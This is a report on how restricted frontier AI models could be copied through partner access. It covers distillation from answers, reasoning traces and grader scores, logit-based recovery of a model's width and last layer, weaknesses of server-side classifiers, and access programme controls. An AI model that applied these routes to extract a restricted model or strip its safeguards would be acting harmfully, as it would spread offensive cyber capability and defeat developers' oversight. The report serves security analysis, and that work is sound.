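# Copying a restricted frontier AI model through partner access: routes, detection and the security of privileged access programmes

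## What is a restricted frontier model, and who is allowed to use it?

A restricted frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day, or a version of one with fewer safeguards, that its developer offers only to approved users. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, both run such programmes, mainly for cybersecurity. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software could help the bank fix them or help a thief exploit them, so the developer tries to control who uses it. The partners it chooses are security firms, operators of critical infrastructure, government bodies, independent testers, and the cloud companies whose machines run the model.

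Partners send the model requests and keep its answers. Companies often train one model on text that another has written, and the new model picks up some of the other's abilities. A partner, or an intruder using a partner's account, could try to copy the restricted model this way without breaking into the developer's computers. How much of it they could copy depends first on what the partner receives.

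### Weights, interfaces and safeguards

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers give the model text and tasks, measure how far its output falls short of a target, and adjust the weights in small steps until the results improve. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the developer. They can also train it further, including to stop it refusing requests.

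Customers rarely get that file. Instead, they use an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to servers that run the model and receive its answers. Developers bill by the token, a fragment of text that averages somewhat less than a word. Because every request passes through servers run by the developer or a company it has an agreement with, the developer can refuse a request or close an account, but it can't use these controls against someone running a leaked copy of the weights.

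Some safeguards are part of the weights, since developers train their models to decline certain requests, and any copy of the weights includes that training. Others are separate programs, such as classifiers, which stay on the server when the weights are copied elsewhere. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it described a classifier as a separate AI system that detects potential misuse and stops the main model from responding.

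Current models also write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, in which they try approaches and check steps before answering. Developers often hide the trace from customers or show only a summary, partly because an imitator can learn more from a worked solution than from the answer alone.

Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often distil their own large models into small ones that behave somewhat like them and are cheap to run. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone does it to another company's model without permission.

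### Three different things that can leak

People use "copying a model" to describe at least three kinds of loss, and "derivative" and "reverse-engineering" mean something different for each.

Losing the weights is the simplest and worst case. The file is the model, so the derivative is either an exact duplicate or a version that the thief has trained further. The thief can run it without reverse-engineering anything. A partner with ordinary API access cannot leak the weights because it never holds them.

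Reverse-engineering here has its usual industrial meaning of studying a finished product from outside to infer how its makers built it. For a model, this means learning facts about its design, including its size and internal layout, the mix of data used to train it, the training methods, and the standing instructions that the developer gives it before a customer's request arrives. A rival might use that knowledge to train a better model from scratch. The developer would then have lost a trade secret, but the rival's model would not be a derivative in the strict sense, because none of its abilities came from the original's outputs or weights.

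Someone can also copy a model's abilities by training another model, the student, on answers from the original, the teacher. The student contains none of the teacher's weights, can differ from it in size and architecture, and may be good only at the kinds of task for which its maker collected answers. "Reverse-engineering" fits this loosely at best, because the maker copies what the teacher does and may learn nothing about how it works. This is the obvious route for a partner, whose access already provides the answers.

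Model extraction covers methods that use a model's answers to work out its parameters or design, or to copy its behaviour.

### Anthropic: Project Glasswing, Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Over a few weeks, it had used the model to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed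 to be hard to attack.

Anthropic restricted the model because it expected such abilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to have them first. By June, the company expected many other developers to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, which they could release without safeguards against misuse (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). If that estimate is right, a derivative of a restricted model does most of its harm before other developers catch up, and a copy that takes a year to build may be no more capable than models already available by then.

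In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which increased the representation of power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose code could be catastrophic if successfully attacked, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

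A week later Anthropic split the model into two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both had the same underlying model. Fable had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, and when one flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos. A US export-control order interrupted access to both models that month, but Anthropic has kept both versions through two upgrades. The current pair dates from November 9, 2026, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirmed that they still share one underlying model.

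Most of what Mythos can do is already on public sale as Fable. At the June launch, Anthropic found that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to the weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. In the November figures for Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Someone who wants to distil the model's general coding or reasoning therefore doesn't need partner access. Only a partner can collect what the classifiers block for everyone else, such as working exploits, penetration tests and much of biology.

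A second consequence is that if the two products share their weights and the classifiers are separate systems, a thief who took the weights behind Fable would also have Mythos, because the restriction is set on the server rather than in the weights.

The held-back capability gives Mythos 5.2 a real but not enormous lead over Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next model down, in finding software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's own test, which used 1,829 flaws that were already public. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them again, while Opus 5.5, running without its safeguards, found 81.3%. Published flaws are easier to find than unknown ones. The article also reports that at an unnamed security firm, one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model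 the firm tried.

### Who now gets Mythos

Since October 6, 2026 the way in has been a broader scheme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out. Every level includes Mythos 5.2, and the levels differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards:

- Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Organisations and individuals can apply, there is no default limit on users, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
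- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users. They must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, among other things.
- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Glasswing members are moving to this level.

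"Restricted" now describes much broader access than it did in April. An independent bug hunter with a passport, a phone for a live selfie and a paid subscription can apply to use Mythos 5.2 with some of its cyber safeguards reduced. The total number of approved users is not public.

Anthropic will refuse access to some organisations, partly because of the risk of leakage. The grounds for refusal in the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* include the risk that someone could divert the capabilities and the risk that someone could compel access, which presumably means a government putting pressure on a company it has power over. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that those organisations will pass the capabilities on or use them for something else.

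Approval for cyber work changes only the cyber safeguards. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, and a cyber partner's biology requests are still subject to the usual blocks. Anthropic's wording suggests that the distillation classifier also stays on for partners, although it does not name that classifier.

### OpenAI: Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1, 2026 that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy for matching safeguards to dangers. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-defended targets given only a high-level goal. In tests led by outside or in-house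 experts, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer once the browser opened a file.

OpenAI still made Astra generally available but restricted its advanced cyber features. A small group of "alpha testers" got access to these first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the testers included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, and that OpenAI declined to name them.

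That programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work and gives approved teams fewer refusals on several mainstream models. Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and exploit development. In September OpenAI expected to extend Astra's cyber abilities to Blue, but by late 2026 it had not done so. According to OpenAI, Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards under Blue, and only Red organisations get fewer refusals on those two models. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

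Red partners can also use models that are unavailable to ordinary customers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, OpenAI built one of these, GPT-5.6 Cyber, on its mainstream GPT-5.6 Sol and trained it for vulnerability research and exploit validation. A newer one, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. Anthropic's Mythos is a public model with some classifiers turned off, whereas a specially trained cyber model presumably has its own weights, and some of its abilities may not exist in any public product. Copying such a model from its answers could therefore reproduce more abilities that are not publicly available than copying Mythos would.

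OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes how organisations are vetted. The applicant fills in a form, the identity company Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI then does its own checks of eligibility and suitability. Red organisations must enforce single sign-on, so that staff reach the model through one company login, and by default GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list. Individuals applying for Blue verify their identity and register a physical security key. A partner may not resell its access or build it into anything that outside customers use. OpenAI directs companies that want to do so to a separate Daybreak Partner Program.

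### Governments, evaluators, cloud hosts and contractors

Security teams are the most visible partners, but others have privileged access of a different and sometimes deeper kind.

Evaluators test a model before its public release. Help Net Security reported that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design did this for the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An evaluator measuring the worst a model can do has good reason to ask for it without safeguards and to test it hard. During a brief early test of Fable 5, the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a single technique for getting round the safeguards on almost any request. A public bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours.

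The US government helps vet applicants for Anthropic's top tier and was among Astra's first testers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) also cites a White House executive order that includes a voluntary framework for companies to share frontier models with the government before release.

Cloud hosts are closer to the weights than any customer is. Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. In such arrangements, either Anthropic or the cloud host may run the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists both an Anthropic-managed and a Google-managed version on Google Cloud, and an Anthropic-hosted one on Microsoft's Foundry service. It is not public which of a host's staff, if any, could access the weights. On Amazon's Bedrock service and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, retained requests and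 answers also stay in the host's own systems, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains.

Contractors who rate outputs are the least documented group. Developers pay them to compare and score a model's answers, and use the scores in training. The answers sometimes come from models that are not yet on sale. There is no public information on how many raters see output from Mythos or OpenAI's cyber models, or under what controls.

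Other people get the model's results without direct access to it. In August Anthropic began working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside their products, and let its own enterprise customers run it through a code-scanning tool, Claude Security. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when a user can steer the model directly, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert can do much less harm. This design also makes copying harder, because a buyer who cannot choose the requests or read the raw answers has poor material for training a student model. Partners can apply to offer services and products on these terms, but for now Anthropic accepts no applications for products that let outside customers prompt the model themselves.

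### Partner access and ordinary access compared

Record-keeping is similar for the two kinds of access. By default, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days on the models that its *Covered Models* lists as its most capable, which include both Fable and Mythos. Some misuse shows up only across many requests, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that detecting it requires data the company can compare "across time and accounts". Staff can read a conversation only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system has flagged it.

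Many businesses dislike this, and some have an exemption called zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no copy. Partners who already have the exemption can keep it for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes a system that monitors records in the customer's own storage. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of safety flags, which the cyber programme normally requires, so for now only organisations with the exemption can use the programme there. OpenAI is trying a different solution called Private Safety Processing, which API projects generally need if they use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) described it as a way to spot patterns of misuse across related interactions while sending OpenAI only a narrow safety signal.

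Ordinary customers also face identity checks, though lighter ones. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, a weak source, reports that Anthropic asks for a government ID and a live selfie before it unlocks certain features.

| | Ordinary customer | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Anthropic: ID and selfie for selected features | Anthropic and OpenAI verify each approved business or individual; Anthropic's upper tiers also require background checks |
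| Safeguards | Fable 5.2 passes flagged cyber and biology requests to weaker models; Astra keeps standard safeguards | Fewer cyber blocks on Mythos 5.2 (all tiers) and on Astra (Daybreak Red only) |
| Volume | Limits depend on the plan | Mythos follows Fable's usage rules; 75 or 25 users in Anthropic's upper tiers; limits in individual contracts not public |
| View of reasoning | Developers often hide or summarise it | Not public whether partners see more |
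| Data retention | Fable 5.2: at least 30 days by default, with some exemptions | Mythos 5.2: the same; OpenAI approves zero retention separately from Daybreak |

The two rows that matter most for copying both have gaps. Reasoning traces would make a partner's records much more valuable to anyone training a student model, and neither company has made public whether partners see more of them than other customers do. On volume, the caps of 75 and 25 limit the number of people, but not how much text one approved person, or an automated agent using that person's login, can draw from the model. On Anthropic's Max and Ultra subscriptions, customers can use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined, then buy credits to continue. The price of a million output tokens has also fallen, from $125 with Mythos Preview in April to $40 with Mythos 5.2 in November, so a billion tokens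 of the restricted model's output now cost $40,000 at list price.

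## How can a model be copied from its answers alone?

The usual method is distillation. Some researchers have instead tried to calculate a model's weights from its answers. This worked completely on the simple prediction services of 2016, and in 2024 it recovered one layer of some commercial language models. No published work has recovered a whole commercial language model this way, so the main threat from a partner with ordinary API access is distillation.

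### Learning from probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the server then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The customer normally receives only the chosen token.

Imagine a vocabulary of four words and an unfinished sentence, "The farmer woke to the barking of a". A good teacher might give *dog* 70%, *fox* 25%, *cat* 4% and *car* 1%. Call the teacher's probability for word k p(k), and the student's q(k). If the student's maker can obtain all four of the teacher's numbers, it can train the student to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

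KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ p(k) · log [ p(k) / q(k) ]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and reaches zero only when the student gives each word the same probability as the teacher does. Suppose the student starts with *dog* at 70%, *fox* at 5%, *cat* at 5% and *car* at 20%. The divergence is 0.36, and *fox* accounts for it. A training step raises the probability of *fox*, lowers that of *car* and leaves *dog* unchanged. The maker repeats this at every position in every answer.

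*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) named the method distillation and explained why the small probabilities are useful. An image classifier may assign a very low probability to a photograph of a BMW showing a garbage truck, but a far lower one to it showing a carrot. The ratios between these probabilities carry information about how the classifier generalises, which the label "BMW" alone leaves out.

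Their experiments with handwritten digits show how much this can help. A small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on the test images. When the researchers also trained it to match a large network's probabilities, it made 74, close to the large network's 67. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they adjusted a single number that made the small network answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s only from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

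### Learning from text

A customer who receives only text cannot compute the KL divergence, because p(k) is unknown. The maker instead collects answers and trains the student to make each of them more likely. For a request x and an answer y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it maximises

log q(y | x) = Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In the farmer example, the teacher's answer will most likely be *dog*. Training on that one word raises the probability of *dog* above 70%, which was already right. It also lowers the probabilities of the other three words, including *fox*, which should have gone up.

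Over many answers these errors average out. If y is a random draw from the teacher, the average of −log q(y | x) equals the KL divergence plus the teacher's own entropy, which measures the teacher's unpredictability and doesn't depend on the student. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) gives the objective in this sampled form. With unlimited answers to every request, the student could therefore learn as much from text as from probabilities, but each answer gives the maker less information than the probabilities would. In a hundred draws of the farmer's sentence, *fox* would typically appear between 16% and 34% of the time, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that *car* would never appear.

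The loss may be smaller in practice than this suggests. Kim and Rush trained student translation models on one likely translation of each sentence instead of the teacher's full range of possible translations. On German–English data, the translation found by their simplest search carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Students trained on such single translations still did better than students trained to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities in one language pair, and about as well in another. A model can also train on another model's text even if the two split words into different tokens, which makes their probabilities hard to compare. *SODA* (2026) reports that further training an existing model on collected text, known as fine-tuning, is still the standard approach to proprietary teachers.

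A second loss is that the student gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. During training it always continues text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any errors. Researchers call this exposure bias. The remedy is on-policy training, in which the student writes an answer and receives feedback on it. With the teacher's probabilities, the maker can easily provide this feedback by looking up how likely the teacher would have been to write each of the student's words. Someone who has only the teacher's text needs another source of feedback.

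Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, built one by training a second network, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. The discriminator D gives each answer a score, and its training minimises

−log σ( D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer) )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. This quantity is small when the teacher's answer scores much higher. The student's training pulls the other way and rewards it for answers that score well. As the two networks train together, the student's answers become harder to tell apart from the teacher's.

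The researchers collected 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and tried both methods on open models. On a student with 14 billion weights, plain fine-tuning copied more of the teacher's exact phrasing, but an automated judge scored its answers lower, at 50.6 against 52.1 for the discriminator method. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7 and the student scored 50.0 before any distillation, so all these gaps are narrow. The test used everyday chat requests, which makes it weak evidence about difficult skills such as exploit writing.

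For a developer trying to protect a model, the way the discriminator gets its data is more worrying than the scores. The discriminator needs only a fixed collection of the teacher's answers, which it can reuse throughout training. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with a method that repeatedly sends the student's attempts back to the teacher for scoring, at considerable cost. Once a partner's records of the teacher's answers have been copied elsewhere, closing the partner's account does not stop the training.

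### Three uses of a teacher

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a model can learn from a stronger model's answers, its reasoning, or its judgments about which answers are better. Companies that distil without permission have taken all three from Claude, and have also used it to write problems for training their own models.

**Answers and reasoning traces.** A request for a proof or a working program may take pages of intermediate reasoning and end in a short answer. If the maker has only the answer, the student must learn to jump straight to it or work out its own route. If the maker also has the reasoning r, it can train the student on both parts:

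log q(r, y | x) = log q(r | x) + log q(y | x, r)

The first term trains the student to work through the problem, and the second trains it to give the answer once the reasoning is done. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer, then converted the records into fine-tuning data for Alibaba's Qwen models.

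**Scores.** In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to a request, a grader scores each one, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The maker is trying to maximise the average score R of the student's own answers:

maximise E[ R(x, y) ], where the student writes y

The teacher can grade the student's answers. Each call then returns perhaps one number, far less than a page of text, but that number is a score for the student's own work, so it helps with the exposure bias described above. The student also doesn't have to solve problems the teacher's way. Where judging a solution is easier than finding one, the student could in principle end up with better answers than the teacher would have given.

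Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic later found that two other Chinese companies, Zhipu and Xiaomi, had also used Claude to judge outputs.

A maker may also want to copy the grader, to avoid paying for every score or attracting attention. *JudgeStealer* (2026) studies how to extract a model's judging ability. But a student learns to exploit the mistakes of a grader that never changes. When Chi and colleagues froze their discriminator, the student found a weakness after about 300 training steps and began writing extremely long answers that scored well but looked nothing like the teacher's. A copied grader would presumably need regular correction from the teacher or from new examples of the teacher's work.

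Reinforcement learning needs many tasks, preferably ones that a program can check. Anthropic found that some campaigns aimed to generate the tens of thousands of unique tasks that such training requires. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. Xiaomi used Claude to rebuild software environments from records of coding sessions, so that a student model could train in them.

Once the maker has a task and an automatic test, it no longer needs the teacher. The student attempts the task, and the test scores the attempt as a pass or a fail. The teacher has supplied only a choice of problems and a way of checking them, which is much less than a worked solution. The student is still a derivative under a broad definition, since some of its ability came from the teacher's output, but it may contain very little of the teacher's wording or methods.

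All three uses resemble ordinary work for a partner with access to a restricted cyber model. A security firm may reasonably ask for an exploit with an explanation, a ranking of bug reports by severity, or practice targets for its staff.

### The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most capable models, lists five common ways to train a student model from another model's outputs. An outsider has only these outputs, while a company distilling its own model can also use internal signals such as the activations inside the network. The brief treats distillation as authorised within a company or where an open model's licence permits it. It calls reasoning traces "chain-of-thought".

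| The Forum's term | What the student's maker does | Use of the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought exfiltration | Collects the teacher's reasoning on hard questions, together with its answers | Answers and traces |
| Chain-of-thought critiquing | Submits draft reasoning and collects the teacher's criticism and improvements | Grader, and source of better traces |
| Chain-of-thought autograding | Gets the teacher to explain in full how it grades an answer | Grader, and source of traces about grading |
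| Prompt generation for reinforcement learning | Trains a discriminator on answers from teacher and student | Answers, converted into scores |
| Synthetic data generation | Collects answers to carefully chosen requests | Answers |

Three of the five entries concern reasoning, which the Forum treats as one of the most urgent targets. The fourth entry's description matches the discriminator method of Chi and colleagues, but its name misleadingly suggests task writing. Task writing has no entry of its own, although the campaigns Anthropic describes used it heavily.

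The Forum also says that distillers tend to want mathematical and scientific reasoning, agentic coding and tool use, the ability to handle images and other media, and general reasoning. Someone planning cyberattacks might concentrate on coding. The Forum concedes that people also use all five methods it describes for benign reasons, which makes adversarial distillation hard to detect.

### Solving for the weights

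Before large language models, an outsider could sometimes calculate a model's weights exactly, without any training. In 2016 Amazon, Google and other companies ran services that let customers build small prediction models and query them over the internet. The answers often included precise confidence values. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that outsiders could use these values to copy the models.

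The simplest case is logistic regression. The model takes a list of d numbers, x, multiplies them by weights w, adds a constant β and converts the total into a probability:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Rearranging gives log[ f / (1 − f) ] = w·x + β. The attacker chose x and can calculate the left side from the model's answer, so each query gives one linear equation. With d + 1 unknowns, d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

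Tramèr and colleagues tested their attacks on models they had built in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to extract an exact equivalent of a digit recogniser. Copying decision trees on a rival service, BigML, required a different method and between 1,150 and 4,013 queries. When they assumed that a service returned only labels, they could still copy several types of model almost perfectly. But they needed up to 100 times as many queries because, as in distillation, labels alone carry less information than detailed numbers.

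Language models are far harder to copy. The attacker can submit only tokens, so they cannot change an input by a tiny amount, and the model has many more layers, of more complicated kinds. But the last step of a typical language model is simple enough to attack separately.

### Finding a model's width from its outputs

Before the model outputs a token, it reduces the text so far to a list of numbers, h, whose length is the model's width. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix of weights, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, Wh, is a list of raw scores called logits, which the model converts into probabilities.

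Take the four-word vocabulary again and give the model a width of two, so that h = (h₁, h₂). Let the rows of W be (1, 0) for *dog*, (0, 1) for *fox*, (1, 1) for *cat* and (1, −1) for *car*. The four logits are then h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. Three requests might produce these:

| Request | Hidden h | *dog* | *fox* | *cat* | *car* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
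| C | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |

An outsider who sees only the last four columns can work out that row C is twice row A minus row B. The logits for any further request will also be a combination of rows A and B. Each row has four numbers, but all the rows lie on a plane in four-dimensional space because the model computed each row from only two numbers. The outsider can therefore find the model's width by counting the independent rows, of which there are two.

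A real model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of a few thousand. The outsider collects lists of logits until each new list is just a weighted sum of earlier ones. Rounding errors make an exact count unreliable, so in practice the outsider looks for a sharp drop in the strength of successive independent directions. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that the same restriction applies to the probabilities that APIs return. Converting logits to probabilities loses only a constant added to the whole list.

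The outputs also reveal W itself, up to a point. In the toy model, someone could double the first column of W and halve every h₁ without changing a single logit. More generally, for any invertible matrix G,

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

so the outputs fit W and WG equally well. An outsider can recover the plane, but not the particular axes that the model uses to describe positions on it.

### What the 2024 attack recovered

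In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues carried out this attack on OpenAI's commercial models with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed that every width they found was correct. At its request, they did not publish the widths of the two newest models, and they extracted the final layer only from the two oldest.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the last layer |
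|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson and colleagues separately estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at 4,096, which was partly a guess. Their measurements gave a figure between 4,600 and 4,650, but faulty readings would have made that figure too high, so they chose the nearest conventional size.

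Both teams used two options that the API offered at the time. One returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The other, logit bias, let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, for instance to block an unwanted word. By combining the two, the teams could reconstruct the full list of logits a few entries at a time.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper proposed was to refuse requests that use both options together, since combining them makes the attack about ten times cheaper. Removing logit bias altogether would be more thorough. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to reconstruct the full list without it, but they disliked removing it because it has legitimate uses. Carlini and colleagues were less confident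 that removal would work, and suggested that other sampling settings might leak the same information.

### Why the method stops at one layer

The last layer is a small part of a model. LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its last layer holds about 131 million of its roughly 7 billion weights, or 2%. The calculation works on the last layer because multiplying by W is linear, so the outputs combine as the toy table shows. The earlier layers are nonlinear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them.

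Researchers have since made progress on individual parts. Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, used 8,193 queries to recover the directions of weights inside one block of a small image classifier, with an average alignment to the true directions above 0.91 (1 is perfect). But they assumed that the attacker could feed numbers directly into that block and read its output, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) has the same limitation, because it tests the attack only on a single isolated block and doesn't try to work back to that block from a full model's output. Hasan and Vassilev note that such access might arise where an operator runs parts of a model as separate modules. That could matter for a cloud host, but not for a partner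 who only sends and receives text.

Even unlimited access to a large language model's inputs and outputs cannot reveal exactly which weights it uses. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies attention, the component that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of a text. It gives an efficient way to calculate the weights of a simplified version with a single "head". For the multi-head version that large models use, it proves that different weights can produce identical outputs for every possible input. An equivalent set of weights would work just as well for a thief, but the practical obstacle is finding even one such set for a model with billions of weights.

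### A student is a new model

The distillation objectives measure how closely the student's probabilities match the teacher's, or how likely the student is to write the teacher's text. Neither objective refers to the teacher's weights, so a student with different weights, size and design can do well on either one. Hinton and colleagues argued that people had been slow to explore distillation because they identified a network's knowledge with its weights. They proposed thinking of that knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a quite different network can learn.

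Carlini and colleagues follow earlier research in distinguishing two goals an attacker may have: accuracy, which means performing as well as the original on some set of tasks, and fidelity, which means giving the same output for every input. Recovering the weights, up to harmless changes like G, would provide fidelity. Distillation mostly aims at accuracy, and only on the kinds of request for which the student's maker collected answers. On other requests, the student's behaviour depends largely on what it had learned before distillation and on how well the new training generalises.

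The maker therefore needs a model to start from, usually one that someone has already trained on a large amount of text, and hardware to train it further. How much ability the maker can get from a partner's records depends heavily on that starting model. The Frontier Model Forum also names the number of outputs collected and the available computing power as limits on what the student can do.

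## How good is the copy, and does it keep the safeguards?

A student model can acquire a useful part of a stronger teacher model's ability, mainly on the kinds of task for which the student's developer collected answers. It keeps the teacher's safeguards only if the developer wants it to. In one experiment with harmful chemistry tasks, an open model closed about 39% of the gap with a commercial model after training only on harmless answers. There is less evidence about cyber ability, and OpenAI's own study of it mainly tested how much a student gains from seeing the teacher's hidden reasoning.

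### Early copies and their style

In 2023 several teams fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights the same way. People who compared the answers often rated the copies as highly as ChatGPT. But on standard tests, the copies closed little or none of the gap between the original small models and ChatGPT unless the training answers closely covered that kind of task. The copies had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but not its factual accuracy. The researchers concluded that starting from a better model would help more than collecting more answers.

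They also found it much easier to copy one narrow skill than to match ChatGPT in general. This matters for restricted models because a security firm's records would mostly cover security work.

Two changes since then have made copying more effective. Imitators may now be able to collect a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Reinforcement learning has also become a standard part of training, so after the imitation stage they can train the copy further on problems whose solutions can be checked. A copy that has learned only the style of a proof or a program fails these checks, and the training pushes it towards solutions that pass.

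### OpenAI's study of cyber ability

OpenAI published its study in November 2026. Its models help customers with coding and defensive security, and OpenAI suspected that a student model trained on this harmless work could learn skills that would also help an attacker.

In the baseline, the student model learned from what a customer normally sees: the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and interactions with tools. In the other version, it also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. Every training run started from the same pretrained student model, so OpenAI could attribute a difference between the two versions to the traces.

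Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, after fine-tuning, the student with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, which O'Shei (2026) describes as lightweight in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that, after this training, the student with exact traces was ahead only when it could use the most computing tested, and the other student did better with less.

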